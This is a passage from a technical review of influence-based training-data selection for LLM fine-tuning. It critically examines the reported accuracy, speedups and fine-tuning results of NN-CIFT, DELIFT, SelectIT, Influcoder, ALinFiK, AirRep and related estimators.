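A good subset doesn't prove that the influence scores are accurate, because the result also depends on the rule used to select examples from those scores. Nayak and colleagues applied five rules to the same LESS scores, and LESS's original rule consistently did worst on three of the five benchmarks, probably because it picks examples close to only a few of the target examples. Round-robin selection was best for small subsets, and rules that spread each target example's weight over many nearby pool examples were best for larger ones.

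Diversity may account for part of the effect. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* uses normalised gradients to measure how far a dataset is from a maximally diverse one, and finds that this distance correlates with how well the trained model follows instructions. Diversity depends on the whole set, but an influence score rates each example on its own, a limitation that Xia and colleagues acknowledge in LESS.

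Differences in example length also complicate these comparisons. In Nayak and colleagues' trials, LESS chose shorter examples than RDS+ and embeddings did for every task. Most trials fix the number of examples, so choosing longer ones means training on more tokens. Nayak and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why the similarity rules did well with larger subsets. Yin and Rush set their budgets in tokens, and LESS led in their trials when they counted only training compute, which fits that suspicion. But they did not test RDS+, so comparing it with LESS on equal numbers of tokens would be more informative.

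Gradients from a model other than the one being trained also work surprisingly well. Xia and colleagues used Llama-2-7B's gradients to choose data for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The results were better than with the target model's own gradients in three of six comparisons, worse in two and equal in one. Nayak and colleagues chose data for Llama-2-7B using gradients from models with only 135 million parameters. The results were at least as good as with random choice on every task, and sometimes better than with Llama-2-7B's own gradients. Gradients from Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, did no better than random choice on several tasks. Influence may carry over between some models, as Xia and colleagues argue. Alternatively, gradients may be a good way to recognise similar tasks, in which case a useful subset is little evidence of how any single example affects the target model.

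Some evidence does suggest that the influence scores themselves help. Without the warm-up, LESS averaged 46.2 over the three benchmarks, against 46.0 for random choice. Warming up on 5% of the pool raised the average to 49.3, and warming up on the whole pool raised it to 50.5. If the gradients measured only general similarity, a longer warm-up would be less likely to matter. The warm-up may not explain the whole gain over the version without one, though, because that version also used plain gradients without Adam statistics.

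Nayak and colleagues ran a more direct test. They ordered the pool by similarity to the target set, divided it into ten bands from nearest to farthest, and trained a separate model on 500 examples from each band. With LESS's scores, the loss on the target set rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest on every task. RDS+ and embeddings showed weak or inconsistent trends, and the farthest band for RDS+ gave the lowest loss on BBH. This is good evidence that LESS can rank groups of examples roughly by their effect on the loss, which its formula is designed to estimate.

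Accuracy did not follow the loss as closely. Among models trained on the nearest 500 examples, those using embeddings scored higher than those using LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the target set. Xia and colleagues had already warned that a lower loss doesn't always mean better answers, especially when the answers are long. The target sets are also tiny, with eight examples for GSM8K and nine for TyDiQA, so LESS can estimate the loss on them well and still miss the data that would most improve the model on the thousands of questions in the benchmark.

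## A small network that imitates influence scores: NN-CIFT

LESS spends most of its compute on calculating gradients for every candidate in the pool. NN-CIFT computes influence scores directly for only a small sample and trains a neural network to predict the rest. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür report that this cuts scoring time by 77% to 99% and barely changes the performance of the fine-tuned models. The reduction seems large for the slowest score, but the reported figures seem somewhat overstated for the others. The evidence that the network predicts individual scores accurately is weak.

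### Scoring a block and predicting the rest

Picture the running example's 75 million scores as a table with a row for each of the 15,000 pool examples and a column for each of the 5,000 target examples. NN-CIFT fills it in four steps:

1. Take 5% of the pool (750 examples) and 5% of the target set (250 examples), and score every pair with an existing method such as LESS. This gives 750 × 250 = 187,500 scores, or 0.25% of the table.
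2. Turn each example into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Join the two embeddings of each scored pair end to end, and train a small network to predict the score from the resulting 2,048 numbers.
3. Use the network to predict the scores of the other 74.8 million pairs.
4. Apply the original method's selection rule to the completed table, and fine-tune the language model on the examples it picks.

The network has two layers. If *e<sub>z</sub>* and *e<sub>t</sub>* are the embeddings of a pool example and a target example, the predicted score is

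$$\hat s(z,t) = w^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W\,[e_z;\ e_t]\big)$$

*W* is a matrix with 100 rows and 2,048 columns, *w* is a list of 100 numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network has 100 × 2,048 + 100 = 204,900 weights, about one for every 39,000 parameters of Llama-3.1-8B. Training takes 20 passes over the scored pairs.

Without the ReLU, the network would rank the pool the same way for every target. Multiplying the joined embeddings by *W* gives the sum of a part that depends only on the pool example and a part that depends only on the target, and the final score would be such a sum too. With the ReLU, a hidden unit can, for instance, stay at zero unless both texts are about mathematics. The 100 hidden units have to capture every such interaction between the two texts.

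The same structure makes prediction fast. One can compute the two parts once per example and store them. Each pair then needs only about 100 additions and 100 multiplications, whereas a forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes billions of operations per token.

### DELIFT: does the example help as a demonstration?

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür trained the network on four existing scores, of which only LESS uses gradients. The slowest of the four comes from Agarwal, Killamsetty and colleagues (2024), in *DELIFT*. It measures how much better the model predicts a target response when the pool example is in its prompt as a demonstration:

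$$U(z,t) = d(t) - d(t \mid z), \qquad d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-p_k)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the target response, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability the model gives to the *k*th correct token, given the correct tokens before it. The distance *d* is 0 for a perfect prediction and close to 1 when the correct tokens get probabilities near 0. If a response has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the distance is 0.55. If a demonstration raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.7, the distance falls to 0.25 and the demonstration scores about 0.30.

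Agarwal and colleagues show that if *d* were the negative log-probability of the response, the score would equal the pointwise mutual information between the response and the demonstration. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the demonstration makes the response. They use the squared differences instead because logarithms become unstable when probabilities are near zero.

A positive score means that the demonstration helps. The NN-CIFT paper prints the formula with the two distances swapped, which would give helpful examples negative scores. This is probably a slip, since the selection rule favors high scores. The difference can range from −1 to 1, but the NN-CIFT network is supposed to output a number between 0 and 1, so the scores must be clipped or rescaled first. DELIFT sets negative scores to zero.

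The selection rule, called facility location, looks for a subset *A* that gives every target at least one good match:

$$f(A) = \sum_{t}\ \max_{z\in A}\ s(z,t)$$

Suppose example X scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three targets, Y is a near-copy with the same scores, and Z scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Choosing X first gives a total of 1.8. Adding Y then gains nothing, because only the best match for each target counts. Adding Z raises the third target's best match from 0.1 to 0.6, which brings the total to 2.3. The algorithm keeps adding whichever example raises the total most, and a classic theorem guarantees that this reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

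DELIFT never changes the model's parameters, so it measures how well a model does with an example in its prompt. This doesn't establish whether the example is also good to train on, and Agarwal and colleagues' own trials had mixed results. They fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on 30% of MixInstruct, a collection of instructions and responses, and measured ROUGE, which is the word overlap between the model's responses and reference responses on a scale of 0 to 100. DELIFT's subset gave 50.3 and a random one 44.7, but the full pool gave 75.0. In another trial, they fine-tuned Qwen2-72B on questions from HotpotQA and tested it on MMLU. It scored 81.7% with DELIFT's subset and 78.4% with the full pool, which they present as a success for DELIFT. But the model scored 82.1% without any fine-tuning, so DELIFT's subset also lowered its score, though by less than the full pool did.

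DELIFT needs a separate forward pass for every pair, which makes it the score with the most to gain from a learned estimator. DELIFT (SE) keeps the selection rule but replaces the score with the cosine similarity between two sentence embeddings:

$$s(z,t) = \frac{e_z \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_z\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

Training a network to imitate this score has little practical use, because NN-CIFT needs embeddings as input, and anyone who has them can compute the exact cosine with about a thousand multiplications.

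### SelectIT: how good does the model think the example is?

SelectIT has no target set. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SelectIT*, ask a language model to rate each example's quality from 1 to 5, but instead of letting it write an answer, they read the probabilities it gives to the five possible ratings. With these probabilities scaled to add up to 1, and *r* as the most probable rating, the score for one prompt is

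$$S = r \times \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\lvert P_k - P_r\rvert$$

The second factor is larger when the model is more confident in its rating. If the ratings from 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the most probable rating is 4. Its probability exceeds the other four by an average of 0.5, so the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A model that is certain of a 3 gives a higher score, 3, despite the lower rating.

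Liu and colleagues repeat this with five differently worded prompts. They divide the mean of the five scores by 1 plus 0.2 times their standard deviation, which lowers the score of examples whose rating varies with the wording. For example, scores of 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 have a mean of 2.0 and an adjusted score of about 1.9. In the full method, several models rate each example, and larger models get more weight in the average.

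SelectIT chose 20% of Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with responses written by GPT-4. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on this subset averaged 36.2 over six benchmarks, compared with 34.1 for both the full set and a random 20%. Choosing examples by length alone gave 35.5 with the same model and tied with SelectIT at 47.1 with Llama-2-13B. SelectIT also favours long examples, so much of its benefit may come from length.

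Because SelectIT gives one score per example, the table has only a single column of 15,000 scores. A 5% sample is 750 scores, which is very few for training a network with about 205,000 weights.

### How accurate are the predictions?

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür measured the network's mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The table shows their results for DELIFT's scores on MixInstruct, grouped by whether the network saw the pool example and the target example during training.

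| Pool example | Target example | Share of all pairs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | 0.25% | 0.072 |
| Seen | Unseen | 4.75% | 0.072 |
| Unseen | Seen | 4.75% | 0.062 |
| Unseen | Unseen | 90.25% | 0.063 |

The four squared errors average 0.067, which the paper describes as low. But squaring makes numbers below 1 smaller, and the square root of 0.067 is 0.26, so a typical prediction is off by about a quarter of the scale. If the true score were 0.5, an error of that size would put the prediction at 0.24 or 0.76.

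They point out that the error doesn't grow on unseen examples, and take this as a sign that the network generalises. It could also mean that the network has learned very little about individual pairs. A network that fits its training data in detail normally does better on that data than on new data, while one that gives every pair roughly the same score does about equally well on both.

One can tell these possibilities apart by comparing the error with that of a constant guess. The best constant is the mean of the true scores, and its mean squared error is their variance. The share of the variation that the network explains is therefore

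$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the true scores}}$$

If DELIFT's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance would be 1/12, or about 0.083, and always predicting 0.5 would give a mean squared error of the same size. The network's error of 0.067 would then mean it explains about 20% of the variation. If half the scores were 0 and half were 1, the variance would be 0.25 and the network would explain about 73%. If the variance were 0.067 or lower, the network would do no better than always predicting the mean score.

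Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür don't report the variance of the true scores or the error from always predicting their mean. One of their two baselines always predicts 0, and the other predicts a random number between 0 and 1. The random baseline is especially easy to beat because its expected error is 0.083 higher than that of always predicting 0.5, whatever the true scores are.

A later comparison of four embedding models makes the problem more serious. The network was trained on 5% of the data with each model, and the errors were averaged over five runs.

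| Embedding model | Error when both examples are seen | Error when both are unseen |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large (the usual choice) | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.026 | 0.083 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed L | 0.077 | 0.088 |

They conclude that the choice of embedding hardly matters. But all four errors on unseen pairs are almost the same as, or slightly worse than, the 0.083 that always predicting 0.5 would give if the scores were evenly spread. With E5-Mistral, the network fits the seen pairs much better than with the other embedding models but does no better on unseen pairs, which is ordinary overfitting.

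The comparison gives an error of 0.084 for BGE-large on wholly unseen pairs, which also conflicts with the earlier result of 0.063. The paper reports a standard deviation of only 0.003 between runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The lower figure may be an average over several sizes of the labelled block, including larger ones.

### Why a tiny network might be enough

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür give two reasons why such a small network could replace a language model here. First, their heat maps of the scores show large areas of nearly uniform colour with a few light or dark streaks, so "most data points have the same influence", and the network only has to learn the extremes. Second, they argue that an influence score is very lossy because it reduces two long texts to one number in a narrow range. They tried 46 network shapes with up to five layers, and the small ones did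 about as well as the large ones.

Both points are reasonable, but the first makes the reported error harder to defend. If most scores are nearly the same, their variance is small, so a constant prediction has a low error. Suppose 90% of the scores were 0.5, 5% were 0 and 5% were 1. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.025, far below 0.067, but would be useless for choosing data because it misses every extreme score. Larger networks may not help because the task is easy, or because the embeddings lack the information that the score depends on.

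Data selection depends mostly on the order of the candidates, so a rank correlation would be more informative than the squared error, but Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür don't report one. A low squared error can go with a poor ranking, as in the example above. And if the network predicted every score 0.26 too high, the ranking would be perfect despite a squared error of about 0.067.

Noise in the predictions may also do less harm than it seems, because a candidate's value depends on many targets. Averaging 5,000 independent errors would reduce a typical error from 0.26 to about 0.004. The network's errors are unlikely to be independent, though, since all 5,000 predictions for a candidate use the same embedding, and a misleading embedding would skew many of them in the same way. Facility location also uses each target's best match instead of an average, so it can select candidates whose predicted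 scores happen to be too high.

### Results after fine-tuning

The more practical test is whether examples chosen with the network's imitation of a score train as good a model as examples chosen with the original. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür selected 30% of the pool both ways for each score, using three models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small) and three datasets (MixInstruct, Alpaca and MMLU).

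For comparison, they also tried a simpler shortcut, computing the original scores with DistilGPT2, an old language model with 88 million parameters, as a proxy. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights in compressed form. The MixInstruct figures are ROUGE scores, and the MMLU figures are percentages of correct answers.

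| Score | MixInstruct, original | MixInstruct, DistilGPT2 | MixInstruct, NN-CIFT | MMLU, original | MMLU, DistilGPT2 | MMLU, NN-CIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectIT | 50.3 | 44.9 | 50.9 | 73.0 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| LESS | 51.2 | 48.6 | 51.6 | 76.7 | 74.1 | 76.5 |
| DELIFT (SE) | 51.4 | 49.4 | 50.5 | 79.8 | 76.1 | 79.8 |
| DELIFT | 55.6 | 48.2 | 55.9 | 83.1 | 78.5 | 83.6 |

A random 30% of the pool gave 41.7 on MixInstruct and 71.9 on MMLU, and the full pool gave 59.5 and 81.6. NN-CIFT's subsets were about as good as those chosen with the original influence scores, and much better than random ones on MixInstruct. This is the best evidence for the method, because a network that had learned nothing would be unlikely to match DELIFT's lead over random choice on both datasets.

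The results are weaker evidence that the network picks the same examples. On MixInstruct, SelectIT, LESS and DELIFT (SE) perform within about a point of one another, although they use quality ratings, gradients and embeddings respectively. If such different methods perform almost equally, a match between LESS and its imitation doesn't show that the two agree on which examples are best. DELIFT's results differ more from those of the other three, so the match between DELIFT and its imitation is more informative. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür infer from the low prediction error that the subsets "would be mostly the same". Counting the shared examples would test this directly, with a baseline of about 30% overlap between two random 30% subsets.

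DistilGPT2 did worse than NN-CIFT in every row of the table, and its largest drop was on DELIFT. The NN-CIFT paper explains that scores based on a model's own behaviour work best when they come from the model being fine-tuned. DistilGPT2 is a weak proxy, though it still beat random selection in all eight comparisons. Nayak and colleagues got useful gradients from some newer models of similar size, so the result doesn't show that learned estimators beat good proxy models.

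### The 0.16% difference

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür report that performance with NN-CIFT differs from performance with the original scores by an average of 0.16% across these trials. A footnote defines this as the average of the absolute differences, each divided by the original result. But recalculating it from the published tables gives about 1.1%. The published figure matches an average in which gains cancel losses, so that a 3% rise and a 3% fall average to zero instead of 3%.

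Comparing the paper's first and final versions supports this reading. The first version, *Data Valuation using Neural Networks for Efficient Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür, 2025), reported a difference of 1.39% for Llama. The final version has the same MixInstruct and Alpaca results for Llama and adds MMLU, but reports a difference of 0.13%. Adding eight MMLU comparisons to the existing 48 could not lower an average of absolute differences that far.

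The calculation also includes a probable misprint. A language model graded the responses from 1 to 5, and the reported scores are 3.25 for SelectIT's subset and 2.28 for its imitation, although every other measure in that comparison barely differed between the two. If the 2.28 should be 3.28, the average absolute difference falls to just under 1%.

A difference of 1% is still small and may just be normal variation between training runs, which is how Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür explain the 0.16%. But all the main results come from single runs, so the size of that variation is unknown. Some individual differences were larger. For Qwen2.5 on Alpaca, the ROUGE score was 48.7 with NN-CIFT and 46.3 with DELIFT.

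The average also includes results without fine-tuning. In half of the trials, the model instead received a prompt containing the five examples from the chosen subset that were most similar to the question. Because the similarity search does much of the selection, two quite different subsets could give similar results as long as both contain a few relevant examples.

The Phi-3 results have a separate problem. In the paper's first version, the seven MixInstruct rows for Phi-3 that don't involve NN-CIFT or DistilGPT2 match, to the last digit, the rows that Agarwal and colleagues had published for Qwen2-72B, a model about ten times as large. At least one of the labels must be wrong. The final version moved Phi-3 out of the main results, but two of the rows (no fine-tuning and the full pool) still appear in its appendix.

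### Smaller subsets

The appendix repeats the trials with 10% and 20% of the pool. The table gives ROUGE scores for Llama-3.1-8B on MixInstruct after fine-tuning.

| Score | 10%, original | 10%, NN-CIFT | 20%, original | 20%, NN-CIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.2 | – | 39.1 | – |
| SelectIT | 37.0 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| LESS | 37.5 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 |
| DELIFT (SE) | 36.8 | 37.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
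| DELIFT | 37.6 | 37.9 | 48.2 | 47.8 |

At the 10% subset size, SelectIT and DELIFT (SE) did slightly worse than random choice, and the other two methods beat it by less than half a point. NN-CIFT differs from the original scores by an average of 1.14% at this size, over both datasets and all measures. This small difference doesn't show whether the network has learned the scores, because every subset does about as well as a random one, and a network with random outputs would probably have produced a similarly small difference.

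With Phi-3, choosing data by the original scores could be worse than choosing at random. When the prompt examples came from the chosen 10% of MixInstruct, random choice had a ROUGE score of 37.5, while the four scoring methods ranged from 32.6 to 36.5. NN-CIFT's estimates of those scores also did worse than random choice, ranging from 33.2 to 36.3. A learned estimator can only be as useful as the score it imitates, and for subsets this small, these scores often weren't useful.

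The trials in the previous section showed the opposite pattern, with influence scores helping most when the subset was small. Those trials mostly chose data for one task, while Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür want a general-purpose subset, for which a varied random sample is a stronger competitor. LESS also improved by 11 points when its subset grew from 20% to 30% of the pool, while random choice improved by fewer than three. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know whether the 11-point jump is real.

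### Checking the time savings

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür timed every method on two A40 GPUs. With Llama-3.1-8B on the MixInstruct dataset, DELIFT took almost 19 hours, while NN-CIFT's imitation of it took under four minutes. Computing the same score with DistilGPT2 took more than two hours.

In all 16 combinations of model, dataset and score, the published time for NN-CIFT is within two seconds of 48 seconds plus 0.25% of the original method's time. The 48 seconds would cover training the network and making the predictions, and the 0.25% would cover computing the labels.

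The rule makes sense for DELIFT, which runs the language model once per pair, so scoring 0.25% of the pairs takes about 0.25% of the time. But LESS runs it once per example. To score the block of 187,500 pairs, it needs gradients for 750 pool examples and 250 target examples, which is 5% of the 20,000 examples. SelectIT also must rate 5% of the pool to get its 750 labels. The paper also separates per-pair scores from per-example scores when it lists their computational requirements.

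The last column of the table corrects for this. It is an inference from the published times, not a measurement.

| Score | Original (seconds) | NN-CIFT, published (seconds) | 48 seconds plus 0.25% | Estimate with the expected share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectIT | 6,671 | 64 | 65 | 382 |
| LESS | 10,843 | 74 | 75 | 590 |
| DELIFT | 68,076 | 217 | 218 | 218 |

On this estimate, NN-CIFT would save about 95% of LESS's time and 94% of SelectIT's, instead of 99%. The remaining time would be eight times the published figure for LESS and six times the published figure for SelectIT. If LESS needs a warm-up run first, as in Xia and colleagues' version, NN-CIFT wouldn't shorten that run, because even the first gradient requires a warmed-up model.

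The time for DELIFT looks doubtful for a different reason. Scoring 75 million pairs in 68,076 seconds would require about 1,100 forward passes per second. On the same GPUs, SelectIT took 6,671 seconds to process 15,000 examples with five prompts each, or about 11 forward passes per second. DELIFT's prompts contain two full examples, so its passes should not be a hundred times faster. The timed run may have covered far fewer pairs than the full table. If so, the percentage saved could still be right, but many more hours would be saved on a full table.

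The times for NN-CIFT don't include computing the embeddings. The embedding model is far larger than the 204,900-weight network, and it has to process all 20,000 examples. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür leave this step out because the method doesn't depend on a particular embedding model and because many projects already have embeddings for storing, searching or grouping their texts. This is fair for those projects, but others would need extra time. DELIFT (SE), which took 218 seconds in total with an embedding model of 355 million parameters, gives a rough idea of how much. Adding all 218 seconds to the estimate for LESS gives 808 seconds, which still saves 93% of the time.

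The reported speedup for DELIFT (SE) depends on excluding the time taken to compute embeddings. The paper reports a drop from 218 to 48 seconds, but anyone starting without embeddings has to compute them with either method. DELIFT (SE) has little work left after that, and NN-CIFT would add the training of a network.

### What "new data" means

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür's other main claim for NN-CIFT is that it can score new data without recomputing anything. A new pool example needs one embedding and 5,000 quick predictions instead of another backward pass. In their conference slides, they describe this as "not previously possible".

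Their evidence is the network's prediction error on unseen pairs. But those pairs come from MixInstruct, like the ones it trained on, so the test doesn't show how well the network predicts when someone trains it on general instructions and then adds a collection of medical questions or computer code. Kachler and colleagues' estimator, for example, does much worse on such unfamiliar data.

For every score except DELIFT (SE), the network is also specific to the language model that produced its labels. The embeddings stay the same when that model changes, so the network makes the same predictions even though the scores have changed.

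Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür leave shifts in the data to future work and say that training is light enough to repeat in the meantime. That is reasonable at this scale, since new labels and a new network for LESS would take about ten minutes even on the corrected estimate. Knowing when to retrain is harder, because the network scores every text, however unfamiliar. Users would have to score a few of the new examples with the original method from time to time and compare the rankings.

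## Other learned estimators: what they are trained on and when they pay off

NN-CIFT learns from a sample of existing influence scores. Several other estimators similarly learn to reproduce rankings computed from gradients, while AirRep learns from the losses of models that researchers retrained. IProX still computes gradients, but on a smaller version of the model. All of these methods require some computation up front. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many examples need scoring and whether the estimator still works on those examples.

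### Copying a gradient ranking

Influcoder, Kachler and colleagues' method, learns the cosine similarity between LoRA gradients and leaves out the inverse Hessian. For the main experiment, they computed gradients on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 3,000 pool examples and 1,500 target examples. Comparing every pool gradient with every target gradient gave 4.5 million scores from 4,500 gradients. They trained a 68-million-parameter text encoder to make the similarity between two examples' embeddings match the similarity between their gradients. Scoring a new example takes one pass through this encoder.

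The training objective is an equal mix of two losses. Let *S* be the table of true scores for a batch, with a column for each of *n* target examples, and let *Ŝ* be the encoder's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pearson}} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(\hat S, S), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma_\tau(S_j)\,\|\,\sigma_\tau(\hat S_j)\big)$$

Spearman's correlation is unsuitable for gradient training because ranks change in jumps, so the first loss uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead. Unlike NN-CIFT's squared error, this loss ignores the scale of the predictions.

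The second loss puts more weight on the top of the ranking. For each target, the function *σ<sub>τ</sub>* turns the candidates' scores into shares that add up to 1, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the predicted shares are from the true ones. Suppose three candidates have true scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. With the temperature *τ* set to 0.1, their shares are 82%, 11% and 7%. Swapping the first two scores in the prediction gives a loss of 1.42, while swapping the last two gives 0.02.

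With Qwen3-4B as the target model, LoGra took 35.2 times as long per example as Influcoder, and 18.3 times as long when run on a 1.7-billion-parameter proxy. Influcoder matched the target model's ranking better than any of the proxies did, even when trained on only 300 examples. That comparison favours Influcoder, because Influcoder was trained on the same score that produces the ranking.

Kachler and colleagues also ran two tasks from DATE-LM with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and a larger encoder of 400 million parameters. In one, each method had to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of about 10,000 conversations. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for two versions of the pool. In the other, the methods searched 5,473 examples for those that state a given fact. Recall is the share of the fact-stating examples that ranked in the top 50. The second number in Influcoder's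 times is its set-up time.

| Method | Toxicity, heterogeneous pool | Toxicity, homogeneous pool | Seconds (heterogeneous pool) | Facts, recall | Facts, mean reciprocal rank | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.292 | 0.295 | – | 0.349 | 0.583 | – |
| Untrained encoder | 0.544 | 0.554 | 126 | 0.279 | 0.753 | 8 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.404 | 0.422 | 230 | 0.376 | 0.791 | 67 |
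| Plain gradient similarity | 0.631 | 0.689 | 1,373 | 0.493 | 0.836 | 889 |
| LESS | 0.659 | 0.758 | 4,801 | 0.499 | 0.767 | 2,607 |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 0.714 | 126 + 247 | 0.460 | 0.830 | 7 + 462 |

Influcoder came close to the gradient methods on both tasks and took less time, even including set-up. The untrained encoder is a more informative comparison because it takes about as long and needs no set-up. Training raised the toxicity figures by 0.10 and 0.16 and recall on facts by 0.18, so the encoder had learned something that ordinary text similarity does not capture. But it had trained on material similar to the test data, including other toxic conversations and a separate part of the same collection of facts.

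In *ALinFiK*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 110-million-parameter BERT model to read one pool example and predict its average gradient product with the whole target set. The target set isn't part of the input, so a new one would need new labels and more training. To test the method, they hid 5,000 instructions beginning with "Howdy!", each answered with science fiction, among 52,000 ordinary ones. They then used gradients to label a random 5,000 of the 57,000 examples.

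With Qwen2-0.5B as the target model, ALinFiK's top 5,000 contained 3,310 of the hidden examples, compared with 3,512 for LoGra, 3,142 for RapidIn (an earlier gradient method) and 439 for random choice. But a text search for "Howdy!" would have found all 5,000 hidden examples. The result shows that a small network can learn to recognise a distinctive pattern from about 440 labelled cases, which is much easier than recognising useful training data.

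ALinFiK's reported savings also leave out the time and memory needed to compute the labels. The reported figures are 1.8 GB of GPU memory and 12 minutes for every target model, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, but an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB by itself. RapidIn needed 6.3 hours to score all 57,000 examples with Qwen2-0.5B. At that speed, labelling 5,000 would take about 33 minutes. With that time included, ALinFiK would be roughly 8 times as fast as RapidIn instead of the reported 32.

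### Learning from retraining outcomes

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, built AirRep without using gradients as labels. They collected its training data in four steps:

1. Draw 100,000 training examples and 10,000 validation examples from a large dataset, and form 100 random subsets of 1,000 training examples.
2. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B on each subset and record its loss on every validation example.
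3. For each validation example, subtract the average of its 100 losses, divide by their variance, and flip the sign. A high number then means that the subset was unusually helpful for that example.
4. Repeat the process 100 times, for a total of 10,000 fine-tuning runs.

AirRep learns to predict which of two subsets helped a validation example more. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the measured helpfulness of subset *i* and *f<sub>i</sub>* is AirRep's score for it, the loss is

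$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i,j:\ r_i > r_j} w_{ij}\,\log\sigma(f_i - f_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the gap between *r<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>j</sub>*, capped at 5, or zero if the gap is below 0.1. For example, a pair with a gap of 2 adds 0.63 to the loss if AirRep scores the better subset 1 higher than the other, and 2.63 if AirRep scores it 1 lower. A pair with a gap of 0.05 adds nothing, because random variation in training could easily have produced a gap that small.

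To score a subset, AirRep has to combine its examples. The usual approach is to add up or average their separate scores. AirRep instead uses attention pooling, which gives more weight to the examples with the strongest connection to the target. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the dot product of the embeddings of pool example *i* and the target, then

$$f = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_j e^{|s_j|}}$$

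For three examples with dot products of 3, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and the subset scores 2.7. A plain average would give 1. If the second dot product also rises to 3, the pooled score increases only to 2.9, while the plain average doubles to 2. These diminishing returns are desirable when the examples are near-copies. But the weights depend only on each example's similarity to the target, so a near-copy of another example gets the same weight as a different example that is equally relevant.

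Sun and colleagues measured the linear datamodeling score by retraining Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 random subsets of each test dataset. They multiplied the score by 100, so a perfect ranking would get 100. They started from the encoder GTE-Small, which has 30 million parameters.

| Method | FLAN (66 language tasks) | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF (safe and unsafe answers) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
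| Untrained encoder | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 26.8 | 7.7 |
| LESS, one checkpoint | 16.4 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 25.6 | 16.2 |
| LoGra | 19.8 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 26.8 | 18.5 |
| AirRep | 21.1 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 46.1 | 26.2 |

AirRep's lead comes almost entirely from Alpaca and SafeRLHF. On FLAN and Tulu, it beats LoGra by less than a point on average. AirRep scored 19.8 overall with a plain average instead of attention pooling, so most of its advantage over LoGra depends on the pooling. Adding the same pooling to LoGra helped only slightly, because LoGra's gradients had not been trained to work with it.

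The test also resembles AirRep's training, since both involve ranking random subsets by the loss of the same small model. This advantage is fair if the goal is to rank subsets, but it is less relevant to tracing one answer to one document, which AirRep was not trained to do.

*On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced GPTfluence, an earlier estimator that also learned from recorded training runs. It simulates how the loss on a test example changes during training. At each step, it predicts the new loss by multiplying recent losses by factors and adding a constant, all of which depend on the current training batch. For example, if a single factor stays at 0.9 and the constant at 0.1, a loss of 2.0 becomes 1.9 after one step and 1.81 after two. The factors come from text embeddings, so the simulator can also handle examples it never saw in training.

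Across five tasks, GPTfluence's predictions of the final loss had an average rank correlation with the actual losses of 0.86 for a 410-million-parameter model and 0.98 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. TracIn's averages were 0.42 and 0.71. On the translation task, however, even a plain gradient product reached at least 0.96 at every model size, so part of this ranking must be easy to predict.

### Shrinking the model that computes the gradients

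IProX, from *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, builds a proxy from the target model's own weights. It replaces each large weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 1,024 together hold half as many numbers as the original.

The standard way to find *A* and *B* is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components and keeps the largest. This preserves the weights as closely as possible but may discard components that matter for the gradients. IProX therefore rescales the matrix before decomposing it:

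$$S = C_\delta^{1/2}\, W\, C_h^{1/2}$$

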